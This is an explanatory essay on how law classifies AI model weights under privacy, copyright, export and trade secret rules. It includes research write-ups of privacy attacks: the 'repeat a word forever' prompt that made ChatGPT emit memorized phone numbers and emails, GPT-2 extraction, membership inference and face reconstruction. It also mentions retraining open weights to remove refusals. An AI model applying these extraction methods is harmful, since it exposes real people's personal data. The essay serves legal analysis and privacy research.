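# How the law classifies neural network weights, and where its categories fail

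## What model weights are, and what five bodies of law ask about them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Together with the network's architecture, they determine what it outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. They are stored as an ordinary file, which someone can copy, sell, steal or post online.

Since 2018, lawyers, regulators and judges have had to decide what kind of thing this file is, and they have not agreed. If it contains personal data, whoever holds it owes duties to the people concerned. If it contains a novel, every download may infringe the novelist's copyright. If it counts as controlled technology, sending it abroad may require a government license. Legislators wrote these rules for records, copies, blueprints and documents, and weights resemble each of those in some respects,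 but none closely.

### How training sets the weights

A developer starts with random weights and a very large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9.

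The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · ∇L

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and α for the size of the step. After trillions of tokens, every weight is the product of a huge number of tiny corrections, and almost every passage of text has had some part in almost every weight. Most of the legal trouble begins here.

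The weights are fixed once training ends. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon". A separate piece of software, the decoding procedure, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same text each time, small hardware differences aside. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so "Harry" is sometimes followed by "Potter" and sometimes by "Truman". Users see different answers because of this random draw, while the weights stay the same.

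The text used to train Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, was roughly 420 times the size of the weights. The model has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each (Harvard Edge, *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?*, 2026). NVIDIA's catalog entry, *Llama 3.1 70B*, puts the training text at more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 for each weight. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. At one byte per character, the training text would fill about 59 terabytes, compared with 0.14 terabytes for the weights. The ratio is rough because the corpus also includes code and other languages, but no plausible correction would bring the two sizes close.

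A two-byte weight does not necessarily have room for two bytes of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and measured their capacity on random data, which has no patterns to generalize from, at about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure held for a model with 70 billion weights, the model could store around 31 gigabytes, or a sixtieth of a bit for each training token. Lemley and Cooper warn against applying it to such a model, because the models in the study had at most 1.5 billion weights and were trained quite differently from commercial models. Either way, the weights cannot hold all of the training text, but they can hold some of it exactly or almost exactly. The plain text of a 300-page novel takes up about half a megabyte, and Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B produces almost all of one Harry Potter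 book from a short prompt.

### Memorization and extraction

Researchers call this memorization, meaning that the weights encode a particular piece of training data closely enough that it may be recoverable. Ordinary text has many plausible continuations, but in a memorized passage one continuation has nearly all the probability at every step. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. A model will therefore produce a given sequence of fifty tokens less than once in a quadrillion attempts if each token has a probability of 0.5, but about 60 percent of the time if each has a probability of 0.99.

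Extraction is getting a model to output memorized training data verbatim or nearly so. A common test, also used in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026), gives the model 32 tokens of a training text and checks whether greedy decoding returns the next 32 exactly. A match is evidence of memorization if neither chance nor the prompt itself can explain it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) sets out what makes such evidence valid, partly because people who cite extraction research in lawsuits sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't memorized, since another prompt or decoding procedure may extract it. A regulator can therefore show that a passage is in a model, but will find it very hard to show its absence.

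Repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely, but a model can memorize a passage without it. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of small open models with public training data, and some of the memorized sequences they examined occurred in that data five times or fewer. When they repeated an earlier team's memorization test on sequences drawn from that team's list of memorized text, between 10 and 20 percent failed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

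One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a given sentence in a text file, but generally nobody can do this for a passage in a set of weights. Lemley and Cooper stress that the companies are not withholding this information, because the people who build the models typically do not know it either.

Researchers have tried to locate memorized paragraphs within language models. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found that memorization was spread over many layers and components, with stronger traces in the lower layers. One attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens bear on the next one, was especially involved. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as the combined effect of many triggers in the text, and as inseparable from the model's general language ability.

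Eichin and colleagues have since stopped a Pythia model from reciting the memorized sequences in their sample by setting a tiny fraction of its internal weights to zero. The model's predictions on other text got only slightly worse. In models of up to a billion weights, intervening on a single attention head was enough. So memorization isn't simply spread across all the weights. But zeroing the same few weights affected all 64 sequences in the sample, which is closer to disabling recitation than to deleting a particular text. They also leave open what else the intervention disrupts, and whether any of this holds in models with more than 6.9 billion weights, a small size by current standards.

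### Holding the file and querying the service

A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them private. With an open-weight model, such as Llama or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. With access through an application programming interface (API), a customer's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's server runs the model, and only the answer comes back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) concludes that an export control on the weights alone would not reach ordinary users of an API model, because the weights never leave the server. The provider can also filter requests and answers, so a passage may be in the weights but never reach a customer.

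Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. That stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas the developer of a published model can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. Anyone who has the file can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. In practice, an order from a court or regulator will reach the developer and the large hosting sites, but few of the people who already have a copy.

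### Five questions about one file

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the treatment of model weights depends on whether they contain personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal ground for doing so. A regulator who can extract facts about real people from a model may treat its weights as personal data. If identifying people or obtaining their data from the model is very unlikely, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

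In copyright law, the question is whether a work is fixed in the file. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects that embody a work stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. If a model meets this definition for a novel, the model and every download of it are copies of the novel, even if no user ever prompts for the text.

An export official has to decide whether the file is controlled technology. In the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, as distinct from goods and software. Sending it abroad can require a license. So can releasing it to a foreign colleague in an American office, which the rules treat as a "deemed export" to that colleague's country.

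The weights may be a trade secret of the company that trained the model. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep from them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the weights are clearly valuable. Publishing the file ends the secrecy. It is less clear what protects a secret model against a rival who copies its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

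The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have a company delete their personal data, with exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering trained models as well as the training data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe that reading as still very much in dispute. If that reading is correct, a developer has to find a way to remove one person's data from a file that thousands of other people's data also shaped.

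### Items and abilities

These questions rest on the assumption that someone can locate, separate and count what a thing contains, as when a clerk finds a record and deletes it or a judge compares a copy with the original. Trade secret law depends on this assumption least, because a court can treat the whole file as one secret without looking inside. An export rule that lists weights by name can also do without it. Data protection, copyright and erasure depend on it heavily, and it already fits memorized passages poorly. A memorized passage is at least a definite thing to test for, but nobody can find where it is stored in the weights, and the count depends on the test.

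A dangerous capability is an ability of a model, such as writing working cyberattacks, that could cause serious harm if someone misused it. Bogen and colleagues explain why such a capability is harder to remove than a document. A developer can take a particular scientific paper on designing viruses out of the training data and, at great expense, train a new model without it. There is no equivalent procedure for "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", because a model can learn that pattern from many texts, most of which may be harmless and useful for other purposes. Even a model that was never trained on the virus paper may generate something very like it, because models generalize beyond their training data, which is what makes them useful.

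The same entanglement makes it hard to remove an ability from finished weights. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports four experiments with machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Deep edits damaged neighboring skills, while gentle edits left the answers recoverable by asking in another format or retraining the model a little. Locating the knowledge before editing gave no clear advantage. The paper also concludes that open-weight models are not yet capable enough to make such removal critical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning of dangerous capabilities as work to be done. For now, an authority that wants a model to lose a dangerous ability cannot specify in its order which part of the weights to remove. It can try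 to restrict who gets the file or who may query the model, but if the weights are already public, even those restrictions come late.

Developers might instead build models for which the assumption is true. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers chosen knowledge into a designated set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights and release the reduced model, while keeping the full one for trusted users. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for use after a model's main training, which moves hazardous knowledge into added components that the developer can remove. If either method worked at full scale, a regulator could order the removal of a capability much as it now orders the deletion of a record. That is some way off, since the 2025 experiments used Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles as stand-ins for dangerous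 knowledge, in models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Removal of this kind also may not stop a user who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

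## 2018 to 2023: the first arguments that a model is personal data, and the first orders to delete one

Lawyers used to treat a trained model mainly as its developer's intellectual property. The GDPR applied to the personal data used in training and to a company's use of the finished model to make decisions about people, but people had no data protection rights over the model itself. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) questioned this, because some attacks can recover training data from a model or reveal whose data its developer used. A model open to such attacks may itself be personal data, and people would then have rights of access, erasure and objection over it.

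Whether a model is personal data was a practical question. Data protection law restricts trade in personal data, so companies had begun to sell or rent out models trained on it instead. If those models leaked their training data, customers were also getting some of the personal data.

### Model inversion and membership inference

Model inversion means using a model's outputs to work out something about a person that the attacker does not already know. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tried it on a model that suggests doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so the model takes in genetic markers along with facts such as age, height and weight. Their attacker knows a patient's background and actual dose, and wants to know a genetic marker. The attacker runs the model once for each possible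 value v of the marker and gives each value a score. If the marker is the only thing missing, the score comes down to

score(v) = err(y, f(v, x)) · p(v)

where x is what the attacker knows about the patient, f(v, x) is the dose the model predicts, y is the real dose, err is the likelihood of an error of that size, and p(v) is how common the marker is. The value with the highest score is the guess. These guesses were right up to 58 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without the model.

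Most of that gain has little to do with the people in the training data. The model had learned a link between genes and doses that holds for warfarin patients in general, so the attack also works on patients who were not in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues found that the attack was about 4 percent more accurate for the training patients than for others. Only this smaller difference can support the claim that the model contains the training patients' data.

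*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, a later study by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), found a much clearer difference between people in the training data and people outside it. The researchers attacked decision trees that were built from lifestyle surveys and that anyone could download from an online service. The model files showed how many respondents had followed each path through the tree, and the researchers used those counts to infer sensitive answers, such as whether someone had admitted to cheating on a partner. They never wrongly attributed such an answer to anyone in the training data, but did considerably worse on people outside it.

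In the same study, an attacker with only a person's name and access to a face recognition system could reconstruct a blurry but recognizable image of that person's face. The system gave a confidence score for each match, and the attacker adjusted an image step by step to raise the score for that name. For the most vulnerable of three models, skilled workers could use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up almost 95 percent of the time. Rounding the scores made the attack far less effective.

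Membership inference aims more narrowly to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, relied on the fact that models often respond differently to records they have trained on. They built "shadow" models that imitated the target, using data they had chosen themselves, so they knew which records each shadow model had trained on. They then trained another model to tell from the shadow models' outputs which records had been in the training data, and applied it to the target's outputs.

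The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. Some of the models sorted shoppers into 100 types and were built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services in their default settings. On these, the attack's median precision, meaning the share of records flagged as members that really were members, was 94 percent for Google and 74 percent for Amazon. On a model trained on Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70 percent in half of the categories. The attack failed completely on a model that predicted income from census records.

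When a Google model sorted the shoppers into two types instead of 100, the attack's precision fell from 93.5 to 50.5 percent. This is awkward for a legal test based on attacks, because whether a model trained on the same kind of shopping records is personal data could depend on the number of types, a design choice that no shopper would know about.

### From a leaky model to personal data

The legal argument begins with pseudonymized data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with numbers and locks the list matching names to numbers in a safe. Under the GDPR the numbered records are still personal data, because someone with the list can link them to people again. Veale and colleagues compare an invertible model to the numbered records. A second dataset about some of the people in the model's training data corresponds to the list. A company that holds both would then hold personal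 data in the model as well as in the dataset.

Often one company will have the model and another will have the second dataset. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that no single party has to hold all the information needed to identify someone. A published model could therefore be personal data even if its holder has no other data to match it with.

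Membership inference requires a further step in the argument because it does not recover the contents of a record. Veale and colleagues cite *Nowak* (2017), in which the court read "any information" in the definition of personal data very broadly. Information does not have to be private or sensitive to count, so the fact that someone's data was in a training set would count too.

A well-known worry is that the court's approach has made almost everything personal data. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova gave the example of weather readings, which might become personal data if a city used them to profile its residents' behavior. By similar reasoning, any weights that affect a person would be personal data, whether or not they leak information about their training data. Veale and colleagues' argument depends on someone being able to carry out the attack rather than on this broad reading, and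 they expect it would hold under a narrower definition of personal data.

The comparison with pseudonymized records is the step most open to challenge. Those records have a row for each patient, and the list of names restores the link exactly, whereas a model has no rows and inversion usually gives only an estimate. Veale and colleagues encounter this difficulty when they work through the rights that would follow from treating a model as personal data.

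A person who exercised the right of access probably could not demand a copy of the model, since that might expose the data of everyone else in it, but she might learn who had received it. A company that acquired such a model would normally have to tell the people in it where their data came from. It would probably argue that contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, but the GDPR would then require other safeguards, such as publishing the information. Veale and colleagues thought this disclosure might be one of the more useful results, because outsiders could trace how models move between companies.

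The right to erasure was less promising. The company could retrain the model without the person's data, which is expensive, or try to edit the finished model, for which methods barely existed in 2018. In many cases neither would change much, because a good model does not depend heavily on any one person's data. Veale and colleagues suggested that the right might be more effective if people used it together.

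The right to object might let each person who objects veto any use of the model. Running a query on a model could count as consulting the personal data inside it, and nobody can consult one person's part separately. Veale and colleagues call this reading possible, but highly problematic and probably disproportionate.

They described treating models as personal data as a regulatory experiment, perhaps a realistic one, but "far from advisable" as a basis for governing algorithms. They knew of no such attacks outside research, and they called it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw. The argument gives no help to people whom a model profiles unfairly without leaking anything. Proving a leak would also be hard, because the matching dataset might be on a black market where neither the regulator nor the person affected could get it.

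### Language models that repeat their training data

The argument became harder to dismiss once researchers began extracting text from large language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They generated 600,000 samples of text by three methods and ranked them by six measures of how likely each was to be memorized. One of the better measures looked for text that GPT-2 predicted easily but an ordinary file compression program could not compress much, since such text was probably in GPT-2's training data.

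The researchers picked 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations and checked all 1,800 by hand, and OpenAI confirmed matches against the training data. They found 604 different passages that GPT-2 had copied word for word. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in a single training document.

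GPT-2 had memorized some passages of its training text, even though its loss was only about 10 percent lower on that text than on new text. Many researchers had assumed that a model with such a small gap could not have memorized much. Carlini and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with its smaller versions, using web links that one training document repeated many times. The full-sized model reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, the medium-sized one about half of them, and the smallest none.

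Some of the text GPT-2 reproduced was no longer on the web, so a person who got a page taken down might still find its text in the model. Other outputs combined unrelated pieces of memorized text. One described a real murder but attributed it to a victim of an unrelated shooting.

Commercial chatbots at first seemed much safer. They are trained further to hold a conversation, which makes them less likely to continue a random piece of text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave random prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and could identify only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced as part of copied passages. They then asked it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced other text, much of it nonsense but some copied directly from the training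 data.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the outputs with nine terabytes of text from the web, and counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9 percent contained memorized personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, belonging to dozens of people. As far as they knew, the attack did not work on any other commercial model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published it.

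In the same study, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already recited and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed the passage exactly in only 3.5 percent of cases, while a related model with less conversational training did so in 75 percent. A regulator who tested ChatGPT this way would have missed nearly all of the text that the researchers had already extracted. Nasr and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to assess such a model's privacy without access to the version from before its conversational training.

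Extraction avoids two of the difficulties in the 2018 argument. It needs no second dataset, because the model can output a name and a phone number together, and it returns the original words instead of an estimate. The GDPR covers personal data from public sources, so it applies even though these details were often already public. It remained unclear whether a few leaked passages make the whole file personal data. Europe's data protection authorities took no joint position on that question until the European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024.

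### The Federal Trade Commission orders models destroyed

American regulators had meanwhile started ordering companies to delete models, without asking what was in them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law on unfair and deceptive business practices and on children's online privacy. Its first such order against a company concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had acquired Facebook data through a personality quiz. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* recounts that about 270,000 people had downloaded the quiz app, but that according to Facebook the data covered up to 87 million of their friends.

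The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days to destroy the data and everything it had derived, even partly, from the data, "including any algorithms or equations". The company was already bankrupt and had not contested the case. A few months earlier, the FTC had accepted settlements with similar terms from its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan.

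The 2021 case against Everalbum was a clearer test because the company was still operating and the models were part of its business. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete, within 90 days, all "Affected Work Product", a term that covered "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users.

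The order classed face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a picture of someone's face, as information about an individual consumer. Everalbum could keep a customer's embedding if she gave her express consent within the 90 days. The order made no such exception for the models, and the FTC had the company destroy them entirely. An embedding belongs to one person, who can decide what happens to it, whereas a model mixes the contributions of everyone whose photos went into it.

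Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction", and the JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted them with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept their algorithms. Acting Chair Rebecca Slaughter compared the remedy to disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer has to give up the money made from a wrong. In a statement that the law firm Weil quotes in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), she explained that the FTC already did this with the profits of deceptive marketing and could do the same in privacy cases.

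This analogy explains why the FTC did not need a theory of what weights contain. The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company should be able to keep models "that do not themselves contain such data". The order's definition depends on how a model was made, not on what it contains, so Everalbum would have had to delete its weights even if it had proved that nobody would ever recover a face from them.

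In 2022 the FTC used the remedy under the children's privacy law for the first time, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected health information from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. The order also gave them 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with "Personal Information Collected from Children through the Kurbo Program", as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

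The FTC's 2023 complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was largely about how carelessly the company had used face recognition on its customers. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* lists among the alleged failures that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy or consider whether its errors would fall more heavily on people of a particular race or gender. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same. For third parties, the Cambridge Analytica order had required only that Cambridge Analytica tell the FTC who had received the data or anything made from it.

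### What either approach could do about a dangerous capability

Suppose a model can write working cyberattacks. If it is personal data, a European regulator has some power over it, since Veale and colleagues argue that passing on a model that leaks personal data without a legal ground would probably be a data breach. But the regulator would be acting on the leak, which may have nothing to do with the cyberattacks. A developer could retrain the model with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no one person's data noticeably affects the result. If that worked well enough, the model would no longer be personal data but might be just as good at cyberattacks.

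The FTC's remedy is much stronger. The company must destroy the whole file, which avoids the problem of removing a single ability from the weights, and the FTC does not need to prove what the model memorized. Read literally, the words "in whole or in part" would require the destruction of a model with hundreds of billions of weights because of a few unlawfully collected photographs.

A court would probably not order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if only a small part of its training data was tainted. Cambridge Analytica did not oppose its order and the other three companies settled, so no judge in these cases had to decide whether destroying a model for that reason was proportionate.

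The larger difficulty is that the remedy depends on where the data came from. If a developer trained its model on lawfully obtained code and security research, this remedy gives the FTC no basis for ordering the model deleted, however dangerous it turns out to be. Kurbo, by contrast, had to delete its models even if they were harmless. Rite Aid comes closest to an exception, because there the FTC objected to what the system did to people. Even so, the deletion order covered algorithms built with the images, and the FTC needed a separate ban to stop the company from using someone else's face recognition.

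Deleting a model does not stop a company from building a similar one. Everalbum could train a new face recognition model as long as it told its users and got their consent. A developer with a dangerous model could likewise replace the improperly obtained data and train a new model, which would probably have much the same abilities.

A company also cannot destroy copies held by others. To address this, the Rite Aid order required the company to contact third parties, which is feasible when a business has shared its data with a few known vendors. It would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer usually has no list of the people who downloaded it.

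## 2024 to 2026: data protection authorities disagree about what a model contains

Information is personal data under Article 4(1) of the GDPR if it relates to a person and someone can tell who that person is. Under Recital 26, the second condition depends on the means that the holder of the information, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. Information that fails either condition falls outside the GDPR.

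A training set full of names and phone numbers is clearly personal data, and a chatbot's answer about a real person can be too, but authorities disagree about the weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that a language model stores no personal data, because nothing in it relates to a person. Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that whether a model contains personal data depends on what someone could get out of it, which differs from model to model.

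### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts with how a model handles text. A typical tokenizer splits the German question "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?" into twelve pieces, including "person", "en", "be", "z" and "ogen", and the model works only with numbers that stand for these pieces. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") shares some of these pieces, such as "M" and "ogen". In training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", and that in other contexts "he" follows it, making "Mühe" ("effort"). According to the commissioner, the name "Mia Müller" is nowhere in the model, and the link between "Mü" and "ller" is a fact about the German language that contains no information about a woman of that name.

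In the legal step, the commissioner compares tokens with what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these singles out a person or something that belongs to a person, or records facts about a person. A token does neither, and in the commissioner's view the learned relationships between tokens don't either. Information that relates to nobody isn't personal data, whatever means of identification anyone has.

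This shows that no single token is personal data, but neither is any single letter in a text file. A text file is personal data because of the order of its letters, and in a memorized passage the weights almost completely determine the order of the tokens. General patterns of German would not lead a model to follow a private individual's name with her actual phone number. The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key turns the weights back into the complete training data. That is correct, but the GDPR protects a single phone number as well as a complete dataset.

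The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection also responds to the extraction studies by arguing that a matching output may be a coincidence, that attacks take skill and time, and that checking the results requires training data that developers rarely publish. Under *Breyer*, means of identification do not count if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and German criminal law may prohibit bypassing a developer's safeguards. The commissioner notes that the $200 cost of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

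The commissioner's argument is partly fair, since an ordinary user in 2024 probably could not have devised the ChatGPT attack. But coincidence does not explain thousands of exact matches at least 50 tokens long, and someone who extracts a phone number can check it by calling. The commissioner also describes the problem as one observed in fine-tuned models (those trained further for a specific task), but Carlini and colleagues had extracted personal details from GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The argument about safeguards is weakest for open-weight models, because a user who runs the model at home does not have to get past a provider's filter.

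If Hamburg is right, storing a model is not processing of personal data, so a company can keep one on its servers without data protection duties. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. If the developer broke the law during training, the developer remains responsible, and another company may still use the model lawfully. According to the Hamburg commissioner, Denmark's authority took a similar view in 2023 and compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

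The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan found this hard to accept. "It's fascinating that anyone would contend that private data is not being stored", she said in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. Germany's own federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The law firm VISCHER (2024) took the middle position that a model contains the few pieces of personal data it has memorized, in pseudonymized form, and that the prompt is the key. On this view, one must decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key.

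### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, asked the EDPB in September 2024 to settle the matter. The EDPB answered in December with its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, but they still decide each case themselves.

The Board disagrees with Hamburg about what it means for information to relate to a person. In the Board's view, information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. The Board cites the 2018 argument of Veale and colleagues and several of the attack studies, including those on GPT-2 and ChatGPT. It also counts personal data that someone infers statistically from a model, even when the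 data is inaccurate.

Some models are never anonymous, because their purpose is to supply personal data about people in the training set. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to mimic it, and a model designed to answer questions about particular people with personal data from its training. For every other model trained on personal data, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

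- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to.

Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a low average likelihood across people is not enough. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a single document, and a model could fail the test because of those six even if it revealed nothing about anyone else in its training data. The opinion does not give a number for "insignificant", but refers the authorities to the usual factors, such as the nature of the training data, who has access to the model, what other information they have, and how much time and money identification would take.

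Those factors include the available technology and how it develops, so a model's status can change when researchers discover a new attack, such as the one on ChatGPT in 2023.

### What a developer has to show

A developer that claims its model is anonymous must support the claim with evidence. The EDPB tells authorities to examine how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed or pseudonymized personal data before training, and whether it used methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy. They should also review audits and tests against known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training text. No single item is decisive, and passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack.

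The documents should ideally also include the ratio of training data to parameters, with an analysis of how it affects the model. The idea is presumably that a model with few parameters for each training example will memorize less. But the ratio alone is poor evidence, because Llama 3.1 70B had about 214 training tokens per parameter and still memorized most of a novel.

If an authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer therefore has to prove a negative. Developers of general-purpose models trained on much of the web will find it hard to show that their models are anonymous, although the Board never says that such models are personal data as a class.

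### Models trained unlawfully

The EDPB considers what happens when a developer trains a model on people's data without a legal basis and someone then uses the model. Most of the answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

If the model contains personal data and the developer runs it itself, the authority has to judge whether the original breach also makes the later use unlawful. Many developers rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that depends on weighing a company's reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned. The breach counts against the developer in that weighing, partly because people would not expect a company to keep using data it should never have had.

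A company that runs another developer's model has to make its own appropriate assessment of how the developer obtained the data. It should check, for example, whether the data came from a leak, or whether a court or authority has already found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check has to be. Under Hamburg's position, by contrast, such a company does not have to consider how the developer trained the model.

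If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The Board and Hamburg reach the same result here, although the Board requires proof of anonymity. The FTC would have treated such a model differently, since its order against Everalbum applied regardless of what the models contained. A European authority can still punish the original training, and the Board lists deletion of the model as a possible measure. But deletion would be hard to call proportionate if the finished model no longer posed any risk to the people concerned.

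The GDPR generally prohibits using sensitive data, such as health information, unless an exception applies. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set. The Board cites this ruling but does not apply it to weights. If a court did, one memorized diagnosis might bring an entire model under the prohibition, since nobody can separate the diagnosis from the rest of the file.

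### California, France and the Court of Justice

California settled the matter with Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025. It amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information. Hamburg's argument from tokens therefore fails in California. But California's definition excludes much information that is already public, while the GDPR has no such exclusion. A phone number that its owner put on a public website might count as personal information in a model in France but not in California.

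France's authority, the CNIL, followed the Board in guidance it issued in July 2025. It expects developers to analyze whether their models are anonymous and to test them with attacks if there is any doubt. Under the guidance, a service built on a model that contains personal data may still fall outside the GDPR if the service's safeguards make it very unlikely that users will obtain that data.

The Court of Justice's judgment of September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* bears on model weights, although the Court has not ruled on them. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list linking codes to names. The Court rejected the idea that pseudonymized data is personal "in all cases and for every person", so the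 same file can be personal data for one company and not for another. An article in the National Law Review places the judgment in a long line of cases in which data counts as personal only if the recipient can identify someone from it.

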